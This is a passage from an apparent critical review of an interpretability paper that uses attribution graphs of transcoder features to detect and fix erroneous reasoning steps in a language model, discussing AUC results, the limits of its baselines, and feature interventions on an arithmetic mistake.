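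It also transferred poorly. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the best method without graphs, and one trained on true-or-false problems did worse than chance. Training on all three kinds of problem restored most of the performance. One classifier can therefore learn several patterns of error, but the results gave no evidence of a general sign of faulty reasoning.

The classifier might partly detect which steps are difficult rather than which ones went wrong. A sentence such as "Let's solve this step by step" counts as a correct step in GSM8K, so a classifier that only detected whether a step contained a calculation would beat chance. When the researchers computed the graph before the model had written the step, and so before it had made the mistake, the AUC was 0.703 on GSM8K and 0.860 on arithmetic. Computing the graph after the step raised the arithmetic AUC to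 0.925 but left the GSM8K AUC unchanged. The increase on arithmetic is better evidence that the graph reflects the error itself.

Wording alone probably doesn't explain the results. On two of the three kinds of problem, the best linear probe used the token embeddings, which makes it a weighted word count, and it was barely better than guessing. Oddly, though, probes on later layers did no better. The probes may have trained badly because they had so few wrong steps to learn from. If so, they are a weak comparison for both wording and ordinary activations.

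The shape of the graph also matters less than the paper's title suggests. Leaving out the statistics on how features are linked lowered the arithmetic AUC only from 0.925 to 0.909, compared with 0.883 when leaving out those on how active and influential the features are. A classifier that used transcoder activations without computing a graph might therefore do nearly as well.

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct individual mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, then wrongly multiplied 14 by 7. Its graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to get 21, then reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

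These repairs show that the features affected the answers, but the researchers report no success rate and no test of whether the same changes would make correct steps wrong. The multiplication feature was in the model's last layer, where a feature can influence only the choice of the next token. Setting it to zero made the model less likely to begin the step with "Multiply", and once the model had written "Add" instead, the rest of the step followed from that word. Changing "Multiply" to "Add" by hand might have worked just as well.
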